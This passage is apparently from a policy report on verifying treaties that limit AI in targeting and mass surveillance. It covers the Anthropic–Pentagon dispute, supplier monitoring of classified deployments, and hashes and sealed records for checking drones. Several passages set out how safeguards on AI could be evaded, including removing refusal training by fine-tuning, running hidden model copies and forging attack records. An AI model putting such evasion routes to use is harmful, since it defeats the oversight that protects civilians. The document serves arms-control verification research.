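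A declaration under the deployment clause would list the registered models and the data centres where they run. Inspectors could compare the declaration with samples of sealed traffic, once engineers have made that method work at scale. Until then, they could confirm that the data centres exist, but not which models run in them.

Under the use clause, a government would have to declare that no model had selected anyone for attack without a human decision on that person. Human decisions can't be inventoried like chips, and chip inventories, power records and satellite images could look the same whether the declaration was true or false. Harack and colleagues list the burden of proving a negative among the general challenges of verifying AI agreements. It is much easier to show that a state has no hidden data centres, because large numbers of chips have to be housed somewhere and need power.

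Drafters could ask states for figures instead of a denial. An army might report that its software recommended 15,000 people as targets last year, and that officers spent ten minutes reviewing each one and rejected 4,000. Those reviews would have taken 2,500 hours, so the report could be shown to be false if the army had too few officers on duty to do them. But the army also supplies the number of officers, and a careful liar would make all the figures agree. To check the report, an outsider needs at least one figure from another source, such as a leaked duty roster.

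Making armies declare their targeting software may be more useful. If a treaty required a list of every system that recommends people as targets, a leaked manual for an unlisted system would be good evidence of a false declaration. Nobody would have to prove what an officer was thinking. Nuclear safeguards already work somewhat like this, since a government can violate its agreement by failing to declare nuclear material, even if nobody proves that it wanted a bomb.

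Armies would object that such a list would help an enemy choose which systems to attack or deceive. General-purpose models also make the list easy to evade. An officer can paste files about people into a model that the army declared for translation and ask it to rank them as targets, so the army needs no separate targeting system.

### Reports on AI that states already owe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty covers the use of AI by public authorities and by companies acting for them, and its parties must also address the risks from other private use. Within two years of joining, each party must submit a report on what it has done to apply these rules, with further reports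 after that.

The treaty excludes national defence, so it does not cover how an army chooses its targets. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. A government could therefore leave a surveillance programme out of its report by classifying it as a security matter. Human rights treaties have no such general exclusion, and states report separately to the UN committees that monitor those treaties.

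These AI reports do not exist yet. The treaty, which had 21 signatories in June 2026, takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is not a Council of Europe member, so it does not count towards the three. Even if the other required ratifications had already been in place, the EU would have become bound only in September 2026, and its first report would not be due until September 2028.

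The EU's AI Act requires more specific reporting. It bans police from using AI to identify people in public places in real time by their faces or other bodily features, with exceptions such as looking for a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, national law must allow the practice, and the police need approval from a court or an independent authority, which in an emergency can come afterwards. The police must report each use to two national regulators, one for AI products and one for data protection. The regulators report to the European Commission every year, and the Commission publishes totals without sensitive operational details.

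This procedure allows police reports to be checked against court approvals. If a court approved 40 searches and the police notified the regulators of 25, the other 15 would need an explanation. Neither record would include a search that the police disclosed to no one, although a regulator with access to the camera system's logs might find it. Other governments would see only the published totals, which they could not trace to individual cases.

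The Act has gaps that matter for the sample use clause. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence service could run the same kind of face search without notifying either regulator. Searching stored footage later falls under separate rules for high-risk systems, because it is not real-time identification. The Commission has proposed delaying those rules until as late as December 2027.

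No annual report on real-time identification by police appears to be public as of early December 2026, though regulators may have filed some. The closest published document is the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), which considers whether the list of banned practices needs changing. The bans had applied since February 2025, but in May 2026 governments were still choosing the authorities to enforce them, and the enforcement rules were not due to apply until August. Member states told the Commission that they had little concrete data. The lack of data is mostly because the law is new, and it doesn't show that police are hiding anything. But the EU has independent courts and regulators that can demand records from the police, and it still had little evidence about compliance 15 months after the bans began. Gathering such evidence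 under a treaty between rivals would probably take longer.

Military AI may come under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, which requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Lawyers disagree about when software that recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare.

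Article 36 reviews are of little help to an inspecting state. The article does not require states to publish the results, few governments have described their procedure, and most reviews stay secret. A review also normally takes place before a system enters service, so it does not show how the system is used later. Lawyers may approve targeting software on the condition that an officer examines every name, and a unit may ignore that condition a year later. By then the army may have replaced the model, and would have to decide whether the new one needs another review.

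### What an unchecked report can still do

The Soviet Union took part in the biological exchange from 1987 while secretly developing weapons. Its reports did nothing to stop the programme, but they committed the government to an account that others could contradict. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 Russia admitted, on the form for past activities, that offensive work had continued until that year. The defector mattered far more than the forms, but a government that has filed a false report can no longer dismiss a leak as a misunderstanding about what it was supposed to disclose.

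A state's report about itself can be checked only if it is specific enough to be proved false. If a defence ministry reports that an officer examines the evidence on every person before a strike, a single leaked order to approve target lists without reading them would contradict it. A claim to use AI responsibly is too vague for a leaked document to disprove.

CBW Events points out that compiling a biological report also lets a government check that it knows about all the relevant activities under its control, and makes ministries talk to each other when they otherwise would not. The support unit's chief said that in many countries the officials who compile these reports have no legal mandate to demand information from other agencies. A treaty on AI use could require governments to create such a mandate, so that an official could ask each military command which models it uses to recommend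 targets and who approves the results.

The commands might lie to that official, or the official might lie to other states. Either way, several people would have to prepare a written answer they knew to be false, and each of them could later become an informant.

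## AI run on classified and on-premises systems

Many armies and police forces get their AI models from companies, which might be able to contradict false reports about how the models are used. How much a company knows about that use depends on where the model runs. In 2026, a dispute between the US military and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, brought unusually detailed evidence about this into court.

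### Four ways to run a model

If an officer uses a developer's own online service to ask a model which people in a set of files are probably commanders, the question goes to computers that the developer runs or rents. The developer can run classifiers, which are programs that flag or block forbidden requests. It can also store the question with the answer, the time and the account. Some developers have used such records to report on misuse by states.

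A government that wants more secrecy can install the model in a cloud data centre cleared for classified work and let the developer keep running its filters there. The government and its cloud company then hold the full log, and the developer sees only what the contract allows, for example through employees with security clearances.

A developer may have no further role after delivering a model to a network that has no internet connection. Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model Claude for national security agencies, works much like this. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a program on Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block an answer. The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that can sometimes intervene.

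A military unit that has downloaded a model's weights can run the model without a supplier, as Chinese units do with DeepSeek's published models at their own sites. Logs of the model's use exist only if the unit keeps them, and it can delete them.

| Where the model runs | Who can see a query | Records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | User and developer | Full log, account details, filter alerts | Developer |
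| Government cloud with the developer's filters | User, government and, within limits, the developer's cleared staff | Full log, filter alerts | Government and its cloud company; perhaps the developer for alerts |
| Isolated network | User, government and its contractors | Log, perhaps risk scores | Government and its contractors |
| Downloaded weights | User | Whatever the user chooses to keep | User |

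A full log would be easy to store, so the important question is who may read it. The army in the earlier example, which assesses 100,000 people a day, gives its model about 200 million tokens a day. At roughly four bytes a token, that is 0.8 gigabytes a day, so a year's log would fit on a laptop.

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and the model keeps that training wherever it runs. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners found a solution. A model on an isolated network could likewise refuse to rank people as targets. But the developer would never learn of the refusal, and anyone who holds the weights can usually remove such training with modest fine-tuning.

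### Anthropic's two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* explains that the company considers current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and believes mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

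On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. He also said he might force it to supply Claude without the limits, under a law for goods essential to national defence. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The formal papers followed in early March, under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude.

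The government said it feared that Anthropic could interfere with military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic denied this in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington on 22 April. The company told the court that it cannot access Claude or shut it off once the military has deployed it, Miller and Swift (2026) report in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

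Judge Rita Lin, who heard a parallel case in California, found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot view the military's prompts and cannot alter or stop a deployed model. The model does not change by itself, so updating it means replacing it with a new one, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic had live access. Lin described the two limits as "purely contractual" because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

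Anthropic had therefore set two use rules without being able to tell whether its customer followed them. In February it said that, to the best of its knowledge, the limits had not affected a single mission. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the company would probably have heard about a commander who asked for an exception but not about one who ignored the limits.

Anthropic could not read the prompts, so what it learned about military operations came from other sources. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeals ruling at length, reports that Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Press accounts in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás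 Maduro, on 3 January, and to the software company Palantir. The executive must have been relying on conversations, news reports or guesswork.

A company that supplies an AI model may not know how a military uses it. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombing campaign in Iran, including to identify targets. A strike on the first day of the war killed 120 schoolchildren. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in that strike, he said he did not know. Anthropic's terms did not forbid target identification if humans made the decision to attack. An inspecting state would need more information than Anthropic had, because checking compliance with the sample use clause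 would require knowing whether an officer had considered each person.

The negotiators discussed an arrangement that would have given the supplier more information about how the military used its AI. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Each call would have left a record outside the government, but only of the uses that the military chose to report. Michael thought the arrangement amounted to giving Anthropic a role in approving military operations.

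### The courts disagree

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The designation before her was based on a procurement law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She found that the law did not cover a supplier that argued openly over contract terms, and that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one, under a broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The absence of a kill switch did not change the result, Katsas reasoned, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the military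 cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". The company's motives were irrelevant under the 2018 law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

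The two courts reached opposite results, but their accounts of the technology are compatible. A developer can influence a model's behavior before delivery but cannot see what the model does on these networks afterwards. The developer could train a model to refuse to draw up target lists, and a foreign inspector allowed to test that version could confirm the refusals. Neither would find out what soldiers later asked the model, or whether they had switched to another one.

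On 10 September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude. It had finished moving the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting, months earlier, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael also said that depending on one model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon now wanted several. If it divides its work among several suppliers, each will see at most its own share, even under a contract that lets it see everything its model does.

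### OpenAI's claim that it can verify its limits

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI argues that its safeguards are stronger than those of companies that rely mainly on usage policies, because its models run only in the cloud, it operates and updates its own classifiers, and its cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. It says this will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

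If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, it can see far more than Anthropic could. A classifier that examines queries as they arrive can detect a request that nobody would report voluntarily. But OpenAI does not explain who stores the full log, how much of it the cleared staff may read, or what happens after an alert. The only penalty it mentions is ending the contract.

The classifiers would also produce many false alarms. As a made-up example, suppose the military sends a million queries a day, ten of them for a banned purpose. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the banned queries and wrongly flags one lawful query in a thousand would raise about 1,010 alarms, of which about ten would be real. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 84 hours a day, or a full shift for ten or eleven cleared employees. The military could staff that, but a 99 per cent detection rate is optimistic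 because a lawful query and a banned one can use the same words.

OpenAI has a stronger case when it argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon. A drone that loses its radio link cannot reach the cloud, so it needs a model on board. But a cloud model could choose targets for a drone that stays in contact. An officer who approves a list of names without reading it also breaks the sample use clause, even if the model runs only in a data centre.

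The contract's limits are narrower than OpenAI's summary of them. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where no such rule applies, this sentence does not prohibit the use. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published passage gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the law, regulation or policy that requires human control.

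On 2 March the two sides added that the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans in the United States. The addition also covers personal data bought from companies, which is a gain because such data can reveal a great deal about people. But the word "intentionally" makes compliance depend on purpose, which is the hardest thing to verify. The agreement does not cover intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement.

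Both companies' surveillance limits protect only Americans. A treaty would presumably protect people in every country that joined, so the military could break the sample use clause by monitoring a foreign city, and OpenAI could still find no breach of its own limits.

Amodei called the safety layer in the OpenAI deal "safety theater" in an internal message that the news site The Information published and Lin's ruling describes. He leads a competitor that had just lost its place with the same customer, so he isn't neutral. But outsiders can't test OpenAI's claim either, because the relevant part of the contract is secret.

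### What the contract records reveal

On 8 September 2026, the news site The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract records it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The records cover agreements, each worth up to $200 million, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, as well as later amendments. The government had blacked out many passages.

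The amendment that OpenAI signed on 27 February confirms part of the company's account. OpenAI is to place engineers with the military, and they may work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, which might show whether OpenAI can verify anything.

Biddle found no such section in the released papers on Google and xAI. This is only weak evidence that those companies have no oversight, since The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts covering classified networks. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the close cooperation shown in the records casts doubt on the companies' supposed limits. The engineers help the military use the system more effectively, but they are also the people most likely to notice a banned use.

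The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a dispute, relevant to verification, over whether a document was the final version of a contract. The document called for OpenAI to deliver models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". When The Intercept asked about the phrase, the government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final, signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said that the document was not the final version. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

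The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives it a reason to be suspicious, but the records do not settle the matter. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of the contract with the same number as the disputed document. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but its text is redacted. The journalists could not establish what the two sides had agreed, even with a court case and a legal right to the final documents, neither of which a foreign government would have.

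### What Google and the others accepted

Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Under a clause that PYMNTS quotes from a report in The Information, the system is "not intended for", and "should not be used" for, autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and a government lawyer could argue that the final words also permit mass surveillance if a human oversees it.

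Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful government decisions about how its AI is used, and must adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which says it keeps full discretion over its own filters. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, publicly criticised the clause as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

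According to The Next Web, the Pentagon accesses Google's software through an API (a connection that lets other programs send it queries) on networks isolated from the public internet. Whether a developer sees the queries sent to its model through an API therefore depends on who runs the computers hosting the model and whether data may leave the network.

The Department of War announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX (which has merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that it is unclear which products the contracts cover. Nvidia has published models that anyone can download, and the Pentagon could run one of those without Nvidia seeing any of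 the queries.

### A supplier is not an inspector

Even a supplier that sees every query could do little to help another state verify compliance. OpenAI's cleared employees cannot lawfully pass classified information to China, and would risk prison if they did. The company's right to end the contract protects its own limits on use, not those set by a treaty. If it did end the contract, a rival state might notice but would not know whether the cause was a violation or a dispute over money.

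Suppliers also have reason to avoid asking governments about their operations. The Pentagon cited an Anthropic executive's question about one operation as a reason to exclude the company, and competitors that had accepted broader terms took over the work. The appeals court attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its views. In either case, a company that tries to enforce a limit against its own government may lose government work. A treaty that relied on suppliers would have to oblige governments to protect them, and the inspecting state would need a way to check that they did.

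Supplier employees are more useful as potential informants. Hosting a model with filters and cleared reviewers involves more people than running a model file on an army's own computer, and some of them may object to what they see. Turner's criticism shows that employees will argue in public about a contract, but revealing a classified use would take far more courage.

Many states would have no independent supplier, because a government can train its own model, order a national company to hand one over, or download one. A treaty that depended on suppliers would therefore provide more information about countries whose private companies can refuse the government's terms. It would also give governments another reason to own their models.

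### Could a treaty require hosting?

A treaty could try to provide the outside check that these systems lack. For example, it might include a hosting clause: "Each party shall run any model that recommends people for attack, or searches the data of a whole population, only in a registered facility that keeps a sealed record of every query." The facility would hand over hashes of its logs each day but keep the logs themselves. If a strike later caused a dispute, inspectors could ask to see that day's log in a closed facility.

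This would turn part of a use rule into a deployment rule. A target-selection system on an unregistered computer would break the treaty even if an officer had studied every name. The record could also include when the officer opened and approved each file. Those times would show if an officer had approved 300 names in ten minutes, but an army could hide such cursory reviews by telling its officers to leave each file open for longer.

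States would have serious objections to relying on a model that a foreign or neutral host controlled, and the Anthropic dispute makes some of them easy to predict. Michael feared that a supplier could switch off a model during a battle. That fear was unfounded for Claude on classified networks, but it would be justified under this arrangement. An enemy could also jam the connection or bomb the facility. Anyone who read the logs would learn whom the army was hunting and how it had found them, so a single leak could expose its agents and intercepts.

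Drafters could meet part of these objections by leaving the state that uses the facility in control of it, with no outside connection except for the daily hashes. Nobody abroad could then turn the model off. Inspectors might agree to wait a year or more before opening any log, so that most of the targets would no longer be sensitive. An army would have to concede far less under this version, but the inspecting state would have to trust that the facility recorded everything, or get permission to examine its equipment.

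Even then, the army could run a second copy of the model elsewhere, on a few chips that satellites cannot find. Verifying a hosting clause for targeting would therefore depend on informants and leaked documents, much as verifying a declaration of targeting software would.

Population-wide surveillance is a better candidate for verification. In a populous country, a large model that processed all the data would need a site big enough for satellites to find, and the data would have to flow from cameras and telephone companies to wherever the model runs. Police can also wait several seconds for a result, unlike a unit under fire. A government could avoid the largest sites by first screening people with a small model, but it would find it harder to hide the data connections from the many technicians who maintain them.

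Governments might resist a hosting clause for surveillance more strongly than one for weapons. Armies have let rivals inspect their missiles because they wanted to inspect their rivals' missiles in return. A government that watches its own citizens gains little security from learning how another government watches its citizens.

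## Checking AI in weapons: hardware, installed software and sealed records

Inspectors who walk around an armed drone can see its bombs and cameras, but not whether it waits for a person to choose the target. Around 40 countries have armed uncrewed aircraft, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024). Human operators fire the weapons on these aircraft by remote control, but the same aircraft could attack on their own with different software. The sample use clause would allow a remote-controlled attack if a human had chosen the person to attack, and would forbid an attack the aircraft carried out on its own.

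Harack and colleagues examine four things a state might try to prove about a weapon that contains AI: that the AI cannot access the firing function, that the hardware is too weak for full autonomy, that the weapon contains an approved model, or that soldiers used it lawfully. Inspectors could check the first three in peacetime because they concern what the weapon is able to do, while lawful use depends on what happened in a particular attack.

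### Keeping the AI away from the trigger

To prove that the AI cannot fire the weapon, a state would show the design to an inspector, perhaps from a neutral country, who would look for any connection between the AI and the firing mechanism. The inspector would also have to examine the weapons themselves, because a particular drone may not be wired as the design shows. These inspections would reveal details unrelated to the treaty, and Harack and colleagues warn that an enemy could use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures.

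In *AI Verification*, a paper for CSET, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes a way to show inspectors less of a weapon. A drone has separate subsystems for tasks such as navigation, fuel management and weapon release. The state would open only the weapon-release subsystem, which Mittelsteadt calls a verification zone. The rest could stay closed, including the operating system, and inspectors would assume that any closed part might contain AI. They would then trace every instruction that can reach the weapon. The drone would pass if all of these instructions came from an open part and could be traced back to a human, but inspectors could not rule out AI control if any could come from a closed part.

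A short program at the boundary could make this easier to check. It might accept a target's coordinates from a closed navigation system but reject an order to fire from the same source. Inspectors would need to read only this program, not the millions of instructions behind it. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that current weapons are not built this way. Their subsystems are highly interconnected, the extra program might slow the weapons down, and opening any part of a weapon to inspection makes it more vulnerable to hacking.

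Someone could also rewire the drone after the inspection, though a repeat visit, an informant or a captured drone might reveal it. A simpler way to cheat is to leave the drone unmodified and run the AI on a remote computer that controls it by radio. The drone fires on the same signal whether a person or a program sent it, so an inspector who traces the firing order back to the drone's antenna still can't tell whether a human gave it. Harack and colleagues point out that such a weapon would at least have to stay in contact with the remote computer, which limits its range and lets an enemy stop it by jamming.

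### Hardware too weak for autonomy

A state might instead show that a weapon lacks the processing speed, memory, internal data connections or electrical power to operate by itself. Inspectors would open the weapon and identify its components. Mittelsteadt suggests a quick preliminary check for specialised AI chips, and thinks this would expose less than reading the software, since most of a chip's design is invisible to the naked eye. It would still reveal how much computing power the weapon has, and perhaps who supplied it.

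An AI chip in a drone is only weak evidence that it chooses its own targets. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that a drone may use the chip to steer itself through the last part of its flight after a human has chosen the target. He calls the absence of an AI chip strong evidence that the drone cannot operate autonomously. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and that speed may be enough for a small drone. He expected large drones and vehicles to need special chips to react in time, but warned that more efficient software could change this.

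Mittelsteadt's caution seems right for weapons aimed at people. A drone that flies at any human shape needs much less computing power than one that tries to tell a soldier from a farmer. A hardware limit could therefore ban the more discriminating weapon and allow the cruder one.

Harack and colleagues think both hardware proofs are technically possible but doubt that states would tolerate the inspections. Methods for confirming the relevant facts without revealing the design are still speculative.

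### The software update problem

A treaty might allow some autonomous functions and forbid others. A state would then have to prove that its model follows the rules and is the one installed in the weapon. Inspectors could test the model in a closed facility, much as they would test one from a data centre, and then watch technicians load it into the weapon. However, an enemy who captured the weapon might copy the model.

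An army can replace a weapon's software as soon as the inspectors leave, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an update is far quicker than building another missile or enrichment plant. A drone that passes inspection on Monday can receive a forbidden program on Tuesday and have the approved one back before the next visit. Armies that obey the treaty also update their weapons often, for example to correct faults or recognise a new type of vehicle, so a treaty could not treat every update as cheating.

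Mittelsteadt proposes keeping a hash of the approved code and checking the installed code against it at each visit, or fitting a device that regularly calculates the hash and transmits it. He also suggests a sensor that picks up Van Eck radiation, the faint radio signals computers give off as they work. The sensor would learn the weapon's normal pattern and report anything unfamiliar, without reading the code. In research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a nearly identical method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time.

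Weapons in the field are harder to check, because ageing chips, power lines and radar jammers all alter the signals. The detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms. If an army had 1,000 drones and each drone's sensor gave one false alarm every 100 days, inspectors would receive ten a day. Genuine updates would set off more alarms, since neither the sensor nor the hash can distinguish a permitted change from a forbidden one. Lamberth and Scharre warn that an army that improves its software on the eve of a conflict could set off an alert, and its rivals might conclude that it had abandoned the treaty.

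Other designs would prevent changes instead of reporting them. Lamberth and Scharre mention storing the code in memory that nobody can rewrite, or building it into the chip. Harack and colleagues consider chips that run a model only with a licence, which would let inspectors test each update first. But in a war, an army might have to wait for its enemy's consent to repair its own weapons. Harack and colleagues also describe using encryption so that a model and a weapon work only with each other, but this would rule out updates.

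The least speculative option Harack and colleagues find is for the weapon to encrypt the model with a key held in the weapon's hardware. Inspectors would record a fingerprint of the encrypted model when technicians loaded it, and could check the fingerprint later, possibly even on wreckage, without being able to read the model. Harack and colleagues know of no hardware that does this, and estimate, optimistically, that creating it would take several years of focused work.

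Knowing a weapon's software may not be enough to tell whether it complies with a restriction. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an expert group, told diplomats in 2019 that human control was a more useful concept than definitions of autonomy. It asked them to imagine two weapons that both select and attack targets without human intervention, one of which intercepts incoming munitions. Many people would accept a machine that shoots down a shell by itself but not one that shoots a person, so inspectors would also need to know where and against what the army uses it. iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), which covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), is a four-page overview of problems and possible solutions for policymakers and does not propose a verification system.

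### Checking the attack instead of the weapon

Building the rules into the weapon would be one way to prove lawful use. Some satellite navigation receivers already work this way, shutting down above certain speeds and altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide a missile. Harack and colleagues doubt that armies would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle. The checks would also slow the model and let the army practise getting around them, as would the filters proposed for data centres.

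The alternative is to record each attack and examine the record later. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, worked out how to do this for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants to ban autonomous weapons. They considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and thought states would find the attempt far too intrusive. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, concludes that it may be impractical to verify a ban on autonomous weapons "as such", but that it may be practical to verify a requirement that an accountable human decide on each use of force.

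The draft rules require a human to choose the target and decide to attack whenever an army uses a robotic weapon. A commander who lacks the information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment must hold fire. The rules make an exception for systems that defend people against incoming missiles and shells when humans are too slow to react, but none for attacks on people.

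To check compliance, the army would install a recording device on each operator's console and another on each weapon. Gubrud and Altmann call these devices glass boxes, because their hardware and software would be open for anyone to study. The army would keep the full record of an attack. The box would store only the time of the order to fire and a hash of the record, which would expose any later change to it.

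Suppose an army uses a drone against a man who is setting up a mortar:

1. At 14:00 a captain authorises the attack. She and the drone's operator each have a physical key with a personal code, and the weapon does not work without both.
2. The drone's software outlines three people on the operator's screen. At 14:03:10 he selects the man with the mortar, and at 14:04:25 he confirms the order to fire with a separate action.
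3. The console saves what the operator saw, a video of his hands and screen, his commands and both personal codes. Its glass box stores the hash of this record and the time, 14:04:25.
4. The drone fires one second later. Its own glass box detects the launch and stores the time with a hash of the drone's data. The console also sends its hash and time over the radio link to the drone's box, which shows that the two were in contact.
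5. On their next visit, inspectors from a treaty organisation check that both boxes work and download the contents. They receive only times and meaningless strings of characters.
6. Six months later, a neighbouring state alleges that the drone chose the man by itself. The treaty organisation asks for the full record, calculates its hash and compares it with the one already on file.

If the hashes match, the inspectors can watch what the operator watched and see that he took 75 seconds between selecting the man and firing. Other results would need an explanation:

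| What inspectors find | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The drone fired before the order | An autonomous attack, or clocks that disagree |
| The drone's box has no entry from a console | An autonomous attack, a lost radio link or a faulty box |
| The record does not match its hash | Someone changed the record, or damaged it |
| The army cannot produce the record | Loss or concealment |

The clocks' accuracy matters because only a second separates the order from the launch. A cheap quartz clock can drift by more than a second a day, so the boxes would have to synchronise their clocks regularly, even where an enemy is jamming satellite signals.

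Such records might have helped in a real dispute. A UN report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Kallenborn reports that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it. Without a record from the drone or its operator, outsiders had little to check either account against.

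In Altmann's 2024 update to the scheme, consoles could send their hashes to a national server, from which the treaty organisation would download them without waiting for a visit. A drone that destroys itself when it hits the target would transmit its data to the control station just before the attack. Inspectors would open records after some months, probably not much more than a year, choosing them at random or because an attack looked suspicious. Suspicious signs include reactions too fast for a human, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the army could have operators for. Kallenborn adds that a large group of drones may only be following a preprogrammed route, which is not the kind of autonomy that worries arms controllers.

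### Objections to sealed records

Harack and colleagues doubt that every weapon could store enough data, especially one that operates alone for months. The storage needed depends on how much of the mission the army has to record. Three video streams of 5 megabits a second each produce about 0.6 gigabytes in five minutes, so five-minute records of 10,000 attacks would fit on one large hard drive. A drone that recorded the same streams continuously for six months would need about 30 terabytes. Gubrud and Altmann's proposal needs much less storage because it keeps only the period around each attack, and Altmann notes that armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks.

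False records are a more serious problem, because a matching hash shows only that nobody has altered a record since the box sealed it, not that the record was true. An army could let software choose the targets and fire while a soldier presses buttons in front of the camera. It could also feed the console video from an earlier mission. The box on the weapon makes such forgery harder, because the forgers would have to prepare two consistent records before they knew how the attack would turn out. Inspectors could also compare the video with the weather, the shadows or satellite images of the place. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and that nobody has developed and tested the full scheme.

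An army could also leave the boxes off some of its drones. Gubrud and Altmann propose that states register every remotely operated weapon, and Altmann also proposes visits to bases, observers at exercises and an exchange of photographs and measurements. Registration would be a huge task in a war like the one in Ukraine, where Kallenborn says each side has built more than a million drones. Altmann expects the equipment to cost very little compared with developing and maintaining the weapons. This is plausible for a large aircraft that flies for years, but less so for a cheap drone that flies once.

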